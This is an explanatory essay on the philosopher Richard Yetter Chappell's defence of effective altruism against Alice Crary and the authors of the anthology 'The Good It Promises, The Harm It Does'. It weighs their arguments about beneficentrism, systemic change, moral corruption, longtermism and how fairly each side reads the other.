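# Richard Yetter Chappell's replies to Alice Crary and other academic critics of effective altruism

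## Effective altruism, its academic critics and what Chappell defends

Richard Yetter Chappell is a utilitarian philosopher at the University of Miami who has answered academic critics of effective altruism on his blog, on the movement's online forum and in a journal paper. His main opponent is Alice Crary, a philosopher at The New School in New York, who thinks effective altruism fails so badly that people should abandon it. Chappell thinks its core principles are close to truisms and that campaigning against them is likely to lead to more deaths.

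Effective altruism (EA) is the project of seeking the best ways to help others and acting on them, and also the movement of people who take part in it. Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher whose work helped inspire EA, described two components in Open to Debate's *Does Effective Altruism Get Giving Right?*. The first is altruism, the idea that making the world better should be among our major goals in life. The second is doing some research before giving, as people already do before buying a car or a phone.

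Bed nets are the standard example. Malaria kills many young children, mostly in Africa, and insecticide-treated nets keep off the mosquitoes that carry it. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets. To rank such a charity, an evaluator estimates the cost of buying and delivering a net, how many children will sleep under one who would otherwise have gone without, and how far nets lower the risk of death. Evidence on the last point comes from randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers assign nets at random and compare people who get them with people who do not. The evaluator then calculates a rough cost per death prevented and compares it with the figure for other programmes. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) cites GiveWell's estimate that its top charities save a child's life for about $5,000 on average. At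 that rate, a donor who gives $50,000 a year saves about ten children annually.

Charities are harder to rank when their results can't be measured in deaths prevented. A campaign to move hens out of cages may improve a great many lives a little, while a sanctuary gives a few animals a much better life. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, has to compare them anyway. Crary's campaign against effective altruism began among people whose work fared badly in such comparisons.

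Effective altruists currently focus on four main areas: global health and development, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks (especially pandemics and artificial intelligence), and building the movement itself. Chappell regards these as current best guesses. He considers the willingness to switch causes when the evidence changes essential to effective altruism.

### Beneficentrism

Chappell is a utilitarian: he holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which rightness depends on how good the consequences are. Chappell completed his doctorate at Princeton in 2012 with a dissertation on consequentialism, and later wrote a textbook on utilitarianism with Darius Meissner and William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. *Our Purpose*, a page on the three authors'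 website, describes his blog Good Thoughts as a newsletter about consequentialism in theory and practice.

Chappell defends a view much weaker than utilitarianism against these critics. He coined the word "beneficentrism" for it in *Beneficentrism* (2021), a December 2021 post on his older blog, Philosophy, et cetera, where he defined it as the view "that promoting the general welfare is deeply important". He moved the post to Good Thoughts in May 2022 as *Beneficentrism* (2022), and the definition he now cites from it adds that this "should be amongst one's central life projects". Someone could agree that the general welfare is deeply important and still leave promoting it to governments, but a person who makes it a central project has to do something about it.

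A utilitarian thinks that beneficentrism is the whole of fundamental morality. Chappell argues that other people can combine it with almost anything else they believe, including special ties to family, extra concern for the worst off, values other than well-being, and deontic constraints, which are rules against harming someone even when the harm would bring about more good. He describes EA as the attempt to put beneficentrism into practice, so EA is compatible with these beliefs too. A doctor who would never kill one patient to save five others can still look for the malaria charity that saves the most children. EA also doesn't require anyone to spend all their time and money on it, and can be one project among several in a well-rounded life.

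Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, defends EA without consequentialism, which is good evidence that the two can be separated. In an interview with the University of Illinois Press, he argued that a donor who could save either three distant strangers or one should, other things equal, save the three, because help would prevent serious harm to people in peril. He gives no weight to promoting the good as such, and he thinks that people may decline to spend their lives helping. But he is more demanding than Chappell in saying that effective giving is often morally required. The journalist Matt Yglesias has taken up the term "beneficentrism". Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025) quotes him as saying that beneficentrism removes nearly everything that "trips people up about utilitarianism", because it lets you favour your friends, family and country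 so long as you also care about everyone else.

The view is less neutral than it seems. Chappell allows other values only if they do not "implausibly swamp" the importance of welfare, but he never says how much weight welfare must have. A reader of the 2021 post pointed out that people have limited time and energy, and that many care more about stopping oppression than about relieving misfortune, so those concerns may leave little room for beneficence. An activist who puts justice first in nearly every case may therefore not be a beneficentrist in Chappell's sense, even while agreeing that it is good to help people.

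### The argument of "Why Not Effective Altruism?"

Chappell wrote the paper for a special issue of *Public Affairs Quarterly*, guest-edited by Pummer. When he posted a draft in May 2023, he said in *Why Not EA?* (2023) that he hoped it would serve as a survey of objections for undergraduate classes. The final manuscript is dated 16 November 2023. The special issue, volume 38, number 1, came out in 2024 and includes Sinclair's *Effective altruism and requiring reasons to help others* (2024), a reply to Pummer.

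Chappell argues that some form of the EA project is morally good, and that taking part in it is better than not taking part. He does not claim that anyone has a duty to join. In his view, if you give to an excellent cause when a better one was available, you have made a kind of practical mistake, but other people have no standing to blame you for it. He does leave room for criticism of egregiously wasteful choices.

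Chappell then discusses four ideas that have drawn hostility, beginning with prioritisation. His example comes from a 2016 magazine article in which the head of Oxfam GB said the charity should not work only where schooling is cheap, such as Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan, where schooling costs far more. Chappell replies with invented numbers. If the same money would educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without help. Some children miss out either way, and he thinks that individuals matter here, not the groups they belong to.

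The arithmetic is sound, but Oxfam was also worried about need, since its chief executive spoke of excluding "people who most need the charity's help". Beneficentrism permits giving extra weight to the worst off. A defender of the South Sudan programme could appeal to this, although at ten to one the weight would have to be very large. Chappell concedes that intuitions about fairness might be developed into an interesting critique, but says that nobody has yet done so.

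Chappell makes a similar offer to people who put social justice first. Even if Americans have a special obligation to protect their compatriots from racism, much as parents have special obligations to their children, they could meet that obligation, provided it has limits, and then put their remaining resources toward EA. He doubts that local justice deserves such priority when the global poor are so much worse off, but his argument does not depend on that.

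The second idea is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. A cosmetic surgeon who gives away the extra income may do more good than a family doctor. Chappell restricts the claim to permissible careers, which excludes being a hitman or a drug dealer. He argues only that help does not count for much less just because it is indirect.

Chappell argues that, given that billionaires exist, it is better for them to spend their money on things that help, and that one can say so while campaigning for a system that would produce fewer of them. In a footnote, he sets aside the question of whether dependence on a handful of rich funders distorts EA organisations. This is a major question to set aside, because many of the critics are complaining about influence over who gets money.

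The last idea is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Chappell argues that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. The harder question is whether it is good for additional happy people to exist. Some philosophers hold that adding miserable lives is bad but adding happy ones is merely neutral. Chappell replies that, on this view, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock. Voluntary extinction also looks like the best possible outcome, since it removes the risk of bad lives and the absence of good ones does not count as a loss. He prefers a middle position on which we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist and weaker reasons to add good lives, though the weaker reasons also become weighty when enough lives are at stake.

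Chappell says that the core of each of the four ideas cannot reasonably be rejected. That seems too strong for longtermism. Pummer, who is friendly to EA, says that some forms of longtermism rest on controversial claims about population ethics, and credits Tina Rulli's article in the same issue with showing this.

The paper defends principles, and Chappell says he has little interest in whether critics describe the actual movement correctly. A year later, in a long list of beliefs in *What "Effective Altruism" Means to Me*, Chappell (2024) added that the existing EA community has positive expected value for the world. The list also includes things he does not believe, such as that people should follow crude calculations blindly or neglect their loved ones to maximise the good. A forum user called titotal, who claimed to be probably the most critical regular poster there, went through the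 list point by point. He agreed with most of the principles and with the praise of GiveWell. He objected mainly to practice, saying that efforts to reduce risks from artificial intelligence might backfire and that some speculative grants were plainly bad, including $28,000 to print Harry Potter fan fiction that was free online. This is roughly what Chappell's approach would predict for a critic who shares his aims, though Crary does not share them in the same way.

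### Crary and the anthology

Crary's project started at an animal law and policy summit in Miami in February 2020. As Crary recounted in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020), sanctuary managers, vegan educators and other activists began to compare their experiences. Some said that donors guided by EA had taken away much of their funding. Others said that the threat of losing money had pushed them into work at odds with their missions. Someone proposed a book, and someone else suggested that each of them write a letter to an effective altruist.

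Oxford University Press published *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, edited by Carol J. Adams, Crary and Lori Gruen, in 2023 as the first book-length critique of EA. Its seventeen chapters, by activists as well as scholars, include Brenda Sanders on community-based activism, Kathy Stevens on running a farmed animal sanctuary, a Christian critique by David Clough and a chapter on cultured meat. Nearly all of the book concerns animal advocacy, with a coda on longtermism. The editors say they want to recover activist traditions that they believe EA cannot properly assess and threatens to squelch. Oxford Public Philosophy's *A Review of ‘The Good it Promises, The Harm it Does’* calls the book a "bundle of questioning voices" more than a single argument. In his review of the book, Weltman finds attacks on both EA's philosophical foundations and its practical results.

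Amia Srinivasan, a political philosopher at Oxford, wrote the foreword. She holds that political critique should look beyond how a movement describes itself and examine its effects, including which structures it reinforces, whom it empowers and whom it silences. By that standard, proving EA's principles true would not be enough to vindicate the movement. Many of the contributors have first-hand experience of those effects, which also gives many of them a stake in where the money goes.

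Crary and Chappell also start from different definitions of EA. In the 2020 talk she described it as a programme for finding the contributions that do the "most good" for each unit of time or money, which is close to his account. But in her opening remarks for *Open to Debate*, Crary (2024) said that effective altruists rely on RCTs "or similar" and on the metrics of welfare economics, and called this a highly technical programme with little connection to what people ordinarily mean by reason and evidence. Chappell counts any good reason for belief as evidence, including the historical record of civil rights activism. So an objection to relying on RCTs can apply to some of what EA organisations do without applying to what he defends.

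Chappell separates EA from utilitarianism, but showing that a non-utilitarian can join EA does not answer Crary's objection in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She sets aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist and criticizes the outlook behind talk of doing the "most good". She thinks such talk is confused, whoever engages in it.

### The exchange by date

- **11 June 2020.** Crary gives her talk at Oxford Public Philosophy, urging a young philosopher not to become an effective altruist.
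- **Summer 2021.** The journal *Radical Philosophy* publishes her article. In it she describes EA-guided ratings groups as "king-makers" in animal advocacy, as *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* puts it.
- **May 2022.** Chappell introduces Good Thoughts to the EA Forum in *New substack on utilitarian ethics* (2022).
- **7 June 2022.** In *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* (2022) Chappell asks critics what a better alternative to EA would look like.
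- **2023.** The anthology appears. Chappell publishes his hostile *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023) on 2 May and the draft of his paper a week later.
- **10 July 2024.** Singer and Crary debate EA on the American radio programme Open to Debate. The producers invite Chappell to put a question, and he gives his impressions the next day in a comment under *'Open to Debate' Singer/Crary EA debate* (2024). A longer post follows in August, once the recording is out.
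- **2025.** Chappell discusses beneficentrism in an April interview, *Why Philosophy?* (2025). In June he returns to the hostility that moral reformers meet, in *The Moral Gadfly's Double-Bind* (2025).

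## Crary's argument against effective altruism and Chappell's answer

Crary makes her case most fully in her 2021 article "Against 'Effective Altruism'". The passages Chappell quotes from her chapter in the anthology match the article almost word for word, so his 2023 review of the book answers the same argument, though only in a few scornful paragraphs. He gives parts of a longer answer in "Why Not Effective Altruism?".

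Crary begins with a familiar complaint about what effective altruists fund. She then argues that the fault comes from how they think about morality, so they can't correct it without giving up effective altruism. If she is wrong about that, they could treat the complaint as advice and act on it.

### The institutional critique

The institutional critique is the objection that EA favours measurable short-term interventions and neglects changes to social structures. Crary credits it mainly to economists and political theorists, among them Angus Deaton and Emily Clough. Evaluators can measure a health programme's effects over a year or two much more easily than a political movement's effects over decades, so they tend to recommend the health programme. Critics call this measurability bias and think it does harm because it hides the political causes of misery and weakens the movements that might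 remove them.

Crary's main example is the list of charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended for 2019. Nine organisations received one of its two highest ratings, and at least eight worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, while the other two worked more on changing the food system. The evaluator explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in estimates of the long-term effects of systemic change. Crary thinks the evaluator risks strengthening an industry that makes animals suffer on a massive scale.

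The list shows a preference, which may or may not be a bias. Welfare reforms may have been the better use of the money, and Crary doesn't estimate what it would have achieved elsewhere. One of the two exceptions was the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, so the evaluator did recommend at least one attempt to replace the industry.

Chappell replies that anyone who wants to do the most good has to correct for measurability bias where it does harm. EA funders already support efforts to prevent human extinction, whose value is very hard to quantify. He then poses a dilemma for critics who say that EA cannot recognise the need for systemic change. If their total evidence suggests that pursuing such change is a better bet than the safer alternatives, EA principles favour pursuing it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no basis for preferring it themselves. He expects that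 large funders would pay for systemic change if someone gave them compelling evidence, and that small donors would organise on the EA Forum to join in.

Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo had already made this kind of reply, arguing that effective altruists should also assess social movements, with help from history and social theory. Crary concedes that the reply is "to some extent valid", and in her 2020 talk she called the institutional critique the best known objection to EA but the least threatening. In a blog post about her article, also titled *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, the philosopher Brian Leiter instead considered the institutional critique the decisive objection.

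Chappell's dilemma works against critics who say that EA's principles rule out systemic change, but not against those who say that the people applying the principles misread the evidence. He writes that optimising requires us to counteract the bias if it is "recognizably harmful", but Crary argues that effective altruists are in no position to recognise the harm.

### The philosophical critique

Some utilitarians say that moral thinking should take "the point of view of the universe", a detached standpoint from which everyone's well-being counts equally. From that standpoint, a child dying of malaria abroad has the same claim on you as a toddler drowning in a pond beside the road. Effective altruists also need to compare different benefits, and some use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in perfect health as one and a year in poor health as less than one. With it they can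 ask whether preventing ten cases of AIDS does more good than preventing a hundred cases of severe arthritis.

Crary denies that anyone can see what matters morally from a detached standpoint. She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, philosophers who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War. She takes from them the view that values are real features of the world but "reveal themselves only to a developed sensibility". For example, someone who has never understood humiliation may miss the real cruelty in a remark that a more sensitive listener would hear.

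Crary's objection is about knowledge. She thinks that people who try to step outside every particular standpoint lose the means of recognising what matters, and then read into morality whatever position they already favour. This differs from Bernard Williams's better known objection, which many readers take to be that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity by making them give up their deepest commitments. Effective altruists tend to find that worry self-indulgent.

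Crary uses Foot to argue that talk of the "most good" is confused. Benevolence aims at other people's well-being, but it is only one virtue. It can conflict with justice, which aims at giving people what they are owed. Suppose you owe $100 to a comfortable neighbour, and a stranger would benefit much more from the money. A consequentialist might say that repaying the debt produces a worse result, then look for some reason to repay it anyway. Crary says that if repaying is right, the result is not morally worse in any sense. In Foot's words, we have "found this end within morality, forming part of it", so we can't use well-being as an outside standard for judging every action.

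In his review, Chappell quotes Crary's warning about reading your own position into morality and applies it to her. He jokes that if people with a developed sensibility can simply perceive values, they will perceive that EA funders should give Crary's friends more money. Each accuses the other of presenting existing opinions as insight. The joke doesn't refute Crary, because she thinks a sensibility needs development and can therefore be poor. But it raises the problem of how to tell a developed sensibility from a prejudice.

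Chappell's paper gives a more serious answer. He says that what EA shares with utilitarianism is the innocuous claim that, all else equal, it is better to do more good than less. Crary rejects this claim in the form that effective altruists use, so they disagree about a claim he expects everyone to accept.

In his review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Weltman illustrates EA with a choice between a charity that will help five people and an otherwise equivalent one that will help one. You don't seem to need a detached standpoint to prefer helping five. Foot herself discussed a similar case in 1967, in which a doctor has a scarce drug that one patient needs in full and five others could share. She thought the doctor should save the five. Pummer reaches the same conclusion about distant strangers. Crary can also accept this conclusion, since she allows that it makes sense to speak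 of good states of affairs within the benevolent pursuit of well-being.

Sympathy can also require a way of choosing whom to help, because someone who cares about everyone who is suffering can't help them all. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol who gives to GiveWell's charities but rejects longtermism, reviewed the anthology more warmly than Chappell did. In his experience, effective altruists feel more dismay than most people at the suffering of strangers, and he describes them as taking "the view from everywhere".

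The words "otherwise equivalent" matter, though. If the doctor has already promised the drug to the one patient, counting patients is not enough, and real charities often differ in similar ways. A vegan group in a Black neighbourhood may be responding to a wrong done to the people there as well as improving their health. Crary's objection is serious when someone ranks such a group against a campaign for hens on a single scale. It is much weaker when someone compares two malaria charities, which is the kind of comparison Chappell defends most confidently.

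Crary's own view has a problem when sensitive people disagree. Two campaigners might each have spent twenty years with farmed animals, yet one sees cage-free agreements as complicity with meat companies, while the other thinks that refusing to sign them abandons the hens who are in cages now. Crary thinks that values are objective, so she can say that at least one of the campaigners is mistaken. She also says that a just understanding of injustice must draw on an appreciation of what marginalised people suffer. That would help if one campaigner had ignored those people, but not if both had listened carefully or if the marginalised people disagreed among themselves, and the hens can't be consulted. The article offers no other way to settle the disagreement.

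Effective altruists can't settle every such dispute either, since no experiment can determine how to weigh a hen's suffering against a child's life. But they can separate that question from how much a campaign reduces suffering, where evidence can prove a confident person wrong. Pettigrew makes the related point that people in a community often know what will work there, but the causes of social problems are hard to see even for the people they harm. A developed sensibility may be necessary for recognising an injustice, but it isn't a reliable way to find out which remedy works.

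### The composite critique

Crary then combines the two critiques. In this composite critique, she argues that EA neglects structural change because of its moral outlook, and that effective altruists can't fix the neglect from within.

Crary draws on the philosophy of social science, including the work of Peter Winch. She argues that to understand what people are doing, an observer has to see their behaviour as, for example, a favour, an insult or a theft. These are evaluative concepts, which a wholly neutral observer could not apply. She concludes that effective altruists, by aiming at neutrality, give up the capacities they need to understand a society. In her view, they concentrate on simple interventions because their picture of morality looks plausible only there. Political movements try to change a society's norms, and Crary says that the relevant effects of doing so don't merely obey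 causal laws. She calls attempts to evaluate these movements in EA's terms "manifestly confused".

Crary thinks this explains which animal advocacy groups lose out. Some vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States work through churches, markets and fairs. A rater can count the leaflets another group hands out, but will struggle to assess what ten years of visits to a congregation have changed.

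You plausibly need evaluative concepts to understand social life. An observer who recorded only what people ate at segregated lunch counters would have missed the insult. But once you understand the insult, you can still ask how many people suffer it and which campaign is more likely to end it. The choice between helping five people and helping one suggests that Crary is wrong to say that only a detached standpoint makes such comparisons seem possible.

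Crary also makes causal predictions about what will happen to animals. She warns that welfare reforms may help to perpetuate factory farming, and says that only efforts informed by an understanding of its economic causes "have a shot at being more than accidentally effective". If it is a confusion to judge political action by its causal effects, she can't appeal to those effects to criticise EA.

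In his paper, Chappell answers a similar claim from a 2022 blog post by Crary, Adams and Gruen, who wrote that EA-style metrics cannot quantify "historically sedimented structural injustices". He says that they never explain why. Effective altruists make very rough estimates of the value of humanity's entire future, so he sees no reason why the harms of extinction can be estimated but those of racism cannot. If the critics object only because no credible estimate would rank addressing structural injustice above saving lives from malaria, he thinks they are really objecting to doing more good rather than less. This is a fair challenge, although a sceptic could reply that neither estimate is of much use.

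The editors also wrote, in their introduction to the anthology, that EA has no resources for "fundamentally criticizing" capitalist structures. To Chappell this sounds like an admission that their alternatives are a poor bet for overall welfare. Otherwise, he says, they could defend their politics as a gamble with high expected value, just as longtermists defend reducing the risk of extinction. But read in light of the composite critique, the remark means that effective altruists can't see what is wrong with the structures. If I say that an auditor's methods can't detect a fraud, I'm not admitting that there is no fraud. Chappell's inference therefore fails, but Crary still faces his challenge. If capitalism causes as much misery as she believes, replacing it with something better would improve a vast number of lives, and she should be able to argue for it on that basis.

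Pettigrew comes closer to making that argument than the editors do. He points out that longtermists and revolutionaries both recommend trying to make a very good future slightly more likely, and that both could make things far worse. The choice between reform and revolution then depends on the probabilities, and he thinks either can be rational on the present evidence. He suggests that effective altruists look for more evidence in communes and other small-scale alternatives. Chappell dismisses the revolutionary gamble as not very plausible, but he doesn't estimate the probabilities either.

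Chappell's objection to another sentence in the editors' introduction is stronger. The editors say that EA supports some of the social structures that cause suffering, "thereby undermining its efforts" to do the most good. Chappell calls this terrible reasoning. Even democracy causes some suffering, and the alternatives are worse. A bad structure may also be too costly or too risky to replace. The editors might mean only that supporting such structures cancels some of the good that effective altruists do, which is more believable but leaves open whether EA does good overall.

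### The charge of moral corruption

Crary calls EA "a textbook case of moral corruption". In his review, Chappell says that she asserts this more than she argues for it, and that her reasons remain unclear to him. A year later, in a comment on her debate with Singer, he guessed at her reasons, admitting that he was extrapolating from her written work. He suggested that she counts demands for evidence as corruption because she thinks a person of proper moral sensitivity would just see that her friends deserve the money.

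Crary gives a different reason in the 2021 article, which is that EA owes its success to its willingness to work within existing economic institutions, and that these institutions produce much of the suffering it tries to relieve. Effective altruists encourage earning to give, and Singer has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett the greatest effective altruists in history. Yet they rarely examine the institutions through which their donors became so rich.

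Crary takes the term from Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, as she explains in note 38. Gardiner means a corruption of thought and language that "prevents us from even seeing the problem in the right way". People are tempted into it when they take part in the practices behind an urgent problem and an honest response would require them to give up a great deal. They can do so in good faith, and Gardiner says that he isn't vilifying anyone in particular. So Crary is not accusing effective altruists of dishonesty or greed.

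Chappell is therefore wrong to treat the charge as a bare assertion, but Crary's argument for it has gaps. She doesn't show that EA grew because it suited the rich. Singer's argument about the drowning child may have persuaded many people by itself. Most charities, including the sanctuaries she defends, depend on money that people earned under capitalism, so benefiting from the system can't be enough to make a movement corrupt. She also needs to show that effective altruists avoid thinking about how they benefit. That was a reasonable complaint about much of the literature in 2021, but it fits Chappell's paper less well, since he discusses the objection to billionaires. Gardiner's description also fits poorly with people who give away a large share of their income, although Crary could answer that EA asks the wealthy for their money without challenging their position.

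Chappell makes a similar charge against wealthy academics, writing that they have social and financial incentives to prefer moralities that reward saying the right things over giving money away. He may be right about the incentives, but they don't show that the academics' arguments are bad. Nor does what Crary says about EA's appeal to donors show that the arguments for EA are bad.

Crary's verdict is also harsher than her evidence supports. She grants that the welfare reforms EA groups favour can lessen the pain of many farmed animals and might even hasten the end of industrial farming. But she closes by saying rejecting EA in its current form would be "finally a step towards doing a bit of good". Chappell takes this to mean that saving children from malaria counts for nothing. Her earlier concession suggests that she doesn't believe anything so extreme, but her closing words can easily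 be read that way. She also names GiveWell without ever assessing the charities it recommends.

### Crary on longtermism

Crary extended the composite critique in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (spring 2023). Longtermists hold that an additional happy life makes the world better, and she replies that the question of whether it does is empty because it presupposes the detached standpoint. She also objects that MacAskill and Toby Ord, another of EA's founders, treat artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control as more pressing than climate change because it is more likely to cause extinction. Crary points out that Ord himself expects environmental damage to cause political instability and so make other catastrophes more likely. She suspects that longtermists put AI first because it looks like a problem they could address with the tools they have. She also repeats the charge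 of corruption, saying that the movement profits from the systems that most threaten the future. In *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024), she adds that the movement's funders are rushing to build the AI that they call an extinction risk.

Chappell doesn't seem to have answered this article directly. His paper defends longtermism against people who think additional happy lives are neutral, so it doesn't address the view that the question makes no sense. In his review he complains that the anthology's coda sneers at longtermism without engaging with its ideas, but that complaint would not fit the 2023 article, where Crary discusses population ethics and Ord's ranking in some detail. Longtermism is awkward for her earlier argument, though. In 2021 she said that EA organisations keep to the immediate effects of particular actions because their outlook seems plausible only there, but in 2023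 she criticised effective altruists for planning millions of years ahead.

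## Chappell's review of the anthology and the dispute over fair reading

Chappell's remarks on Crary are a small part of his review of the anthology. He published the review on 2 May 2023 with the subtitle "Critical Essays that demonstrate the need for Effective Altruism". He begins by comparing the book to Frédéric Bastiat's mock petition of 1845, in which French candle makers ask for protection from ruinous competition from the sun. Every improvement disadvantages somebody, and Chappell thinks the book collects the complaints of the people disadvantaged. L'Amorce, a French-language magazine, published a translation of the review and introduced it as an incisive reaction.

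### Chappell's praise and his complaints

Chappell thinks the book's more empirical chapters raise interesting challenges for animal advocates, and he calls chapter 4, "Animal Advocacy's Stockholm Syndrome", by far the most constructive. It concerns campaigns for cage-free eggs in countries such as India, where factory farms have not yet taken over and shoppers can still buy eggs from hens that roam freely all their lives. Animal protection groups recommend cage-free eggs, which come from factory farms, so a conscientious shopper may choose a slightly better factory egg and overlook a much better traditional one. A campaign that helps hens in places where nearly all of them live in cages could therefore harm hens elsewhere.

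Chappell says that effective altruists need to take such evidence into account. He also asks when a funder should put everything into the best bet and when it is safer to spread the money in case the estimates share a hidden error, a question he thinks the book neglects. The Indian eggs are a good example of how estimates could share such an error.

Early in the review, Chappell objects that the contributors describe many harms, chiefly to activists who have lost out on grants, but make no serious attempt to weigh them against the benefits to anyone else. He reports that the word "trade-off" never appears in the book. An example from Pettigrew's review shows why this matters. Krista Hiddema, who wrote chapter 12, approves of spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. At GiveWell's figure of about $5,000 per life saved, the same money would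 save about 120 children. Perhaps people who take in an animal owe her whatever care she needs, but anyone who thinks so should be able to say it while acknowledging that the money could have saved those children.

One advocate of sanctuaries asks whether it is "truly okay to ignore the mind-numbing suffering of those we could save". Chappell completes the question in his own words, taking the alternative to be saving more animals by indirect means. He answers that anyone who declines to do that ignores the suffering of even more animals. He sees this as identifiable victim bias, the tendency to care more about a victim you can see than about many you can't. He is right if the indirect means do save more animals, but some contributors doubt that they do.

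Chappell also complains that he often can't tell whether the authors think EA is bad at promoting welfare or that promoting welfare is the wrong goal. Weltman had the same trouble, and says the chapters on Esther and on Fred, a goat who escaped, sometimes present helping such animals as an effective use of money and sometimes suggest that effectiveness is the wrong test. In chapter 1, Brenda Sanders argues that only people who know how activism works in Black communities can judge its results, but Weltman can't tell how effective she thinks her own work is. An effective altruist should fund her outreach if it does more for animals than cage-free campaigns do, but if she thinks donors owe it support even when it does less, she needs an argument about values.

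Chappell isn't always careful about what the editors mean, either. They object that EA funders support the daily care of rescued animals only when it does further good, for instance by inspiring visitors to support other charities. They say this reduces care and empathy to "mere means to other ends" and makes part of the carers' lives invisible. In Chappell's joking paraphrase, the proper purpose of animal charities is to make their employees feel seen. The editors do mention the carers, but his paraphrase leaves out the rescued animals, who also benefit from the care. He still has a serious point, because the funders are comparing those animals with the far larger number they could help elsewhere.

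Chappell's biggest complaint is that the book offers very little evidence or argument outside chapter 4. Under the heading "The Ugly", he quotes Sanders's charge that failing to fund a Black activist's work in Black communities is "racist, plain and simple". He also quotes chapter 2, in which Simone de Lima describes endorsements by attractive celebrities as "body shaming, ableism, and sexism". Neither sentence would persuade a doubter, but Pettigrew found useful evidence in both chapters. Sanders and de Lima explain that campaigns for meat substitutes will probably change little in low-income communities of colour in the United States or outside the cities in Brazil, because the products cost too much there and the supermarkets that sell them are too far away. Chappell praised this kind of local knowledge in chapter 4, and by quoting only the accusations he makes both chapters look less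 substantial than they are.

### Two bad inferences

One contributor notes that consumption of animal products rose while EA funders gave over $144 million to animal causes, and says this "demonstrates that EA is not effective" at saving animals. Chappell replies that the money may have slowed the rise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country eats 100,000 tonnes of meat a year, and that ten years later it would eat 130,000 tonnes without any campaigns but eats 120,000 with them. Consumption has risen by a fifth, yet people eat 10,000 tonnes a year less than they otherwise would. Finding out whether the money worked requires comparing 120,000 with 130,000, rather than with the starting figure of 100,000, as the contributor's argument does.

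Chappell adds that total consumption is the wrong measure for much of this spending. Cage-free campaigns aim to improve hens' lives rather than reduce egg consumption, and investment in meat substitutes may take years to have an effect. The inference therefore fails, but Chappell gives no evidence that consumption would have risen faster without the money. A donor who had expected consumption to fall by now would have some reason to be disappointed.

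MacAskill once wrote that the EA community would probably not focus on rectifying an injustice if other actions would "do more good overall" while leaving the injustice in place. Gruen draws the other inference, that this comment shows "EA's inability to acknowledge injustice as bad". Chappell replies sarcastically that if injustice doesn't get lexical priority, it must not be bad at all. A value has lexical priority when any amount of it outweighs any amount of everything else. A doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken arm doesn't deny that broken arms are bad.

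Gruen might mean more narrowly that effective altruists count an injustice as bad only because of the suffering it causes, and so miss the wrong done to its victims. That fairly describes utilitarianism, but MacAskill's comment doesn't commit him to that view, because an injustice can be bad in itself and still matter less than something else.

### Is the book evidence against EA?

Chappell says that this is the book we should expect to see "if EA were in fact doing everything right". He is comparing likelihoods. Evidence counts against EA only if it is more likely to turn up when EA is making serious mistakes than when it isn't. People who lose funding will complain whether funders move the money to where it does the most good or move it foolishly. If the chance of a book like this was 90 per cent in either case, its publication would not be evidence about whether EA was right.

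He also considered whether such poor objections might count in EA's favour, but concluded that it was "just a wash", because he expected that many of the authors would have written the same things even if strong evidence showed that EA's programmes were worse than the alternatives. That conclusion fits badly with his subtitle.

This reasoning holds for the bare fact that activists complained, but the book also contains specific reports, such as the one about Indian eggs. To use invented figures again, there might be a 60 per cent chance that somebody reports that cage-free campaigns mislead Indian shoppers if they do, and a 20 per cent chance, through error or hostility, if they don't. The report is three times as likely if the problem is real, so a reader who started at even odds should now think the problem 75 per cent likely. Chappell himself called this evidence important, so he shouldn't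 say that the book as a whole provides no net evidence.

Chappell's review doesn't mention two of the critics' points that have little to do with lost grants. Weltman says that Adams's chapter gives specific details of sexual harassment by people in the EA community. Gruen, in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, points to the scandals in cryptocurrency, the industry in which one of EA's largest donors had made his fortune. These things don't refute EA's principles, but they suggest that the movement was doing something wrong.

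Chappell also quotes nothing from chapter 5, a history of American wildlife conservation that one commenter on the EA Forum thought was among the worst chapters in the book. He barely discusses the case against cultured meat and other alternative proteins in chapters 10 and 11. Weltman calls those two chapters largely empirical, so they were good candidates for evidence that Chappell would accept. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that suspicion about motives applies to effective altruists as well, since people who have done well under capitalism may underrate the arguments against it.

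### The misquoted sentence

The day after Chappell's review appeared on the Forum, Matthew Halteman, who wrote chapter 6, replied in the comments. Chappell had quoted him as telling readers that it was a moral mistake to spend tens of millions on "tech long shots" while neglecting injustices that are hurting vulnerable communities now, and had added that Halteman offered no argument for this and didn't even recognise opposing ones. Halteman pointed out that his sentence begins "One might object that" and describes a worry a sceptic might have. A few lines earlier, he had said that a reasonable person might still think it wise to spend something on reducing the risk of vast future suffering, citing MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

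Chappell apologised within two hours. He said that the passage had struck him as typical of the book, and that he hadn't checked whether his comments were fair to this chapter. He withdrew the criticism but left the quotation in place. Halteman replied that he still hadn't told anyone that such investment was ill-advised, just as "One might wonder whether Keith kills it at Scrabble" doesn't tell anyone that Keith does. Chappell then cut the passage. The review still quotes the phrase "inequitable cause prioritization", from the next page, as the sort of complaint one should expect from people who care more about social justice.

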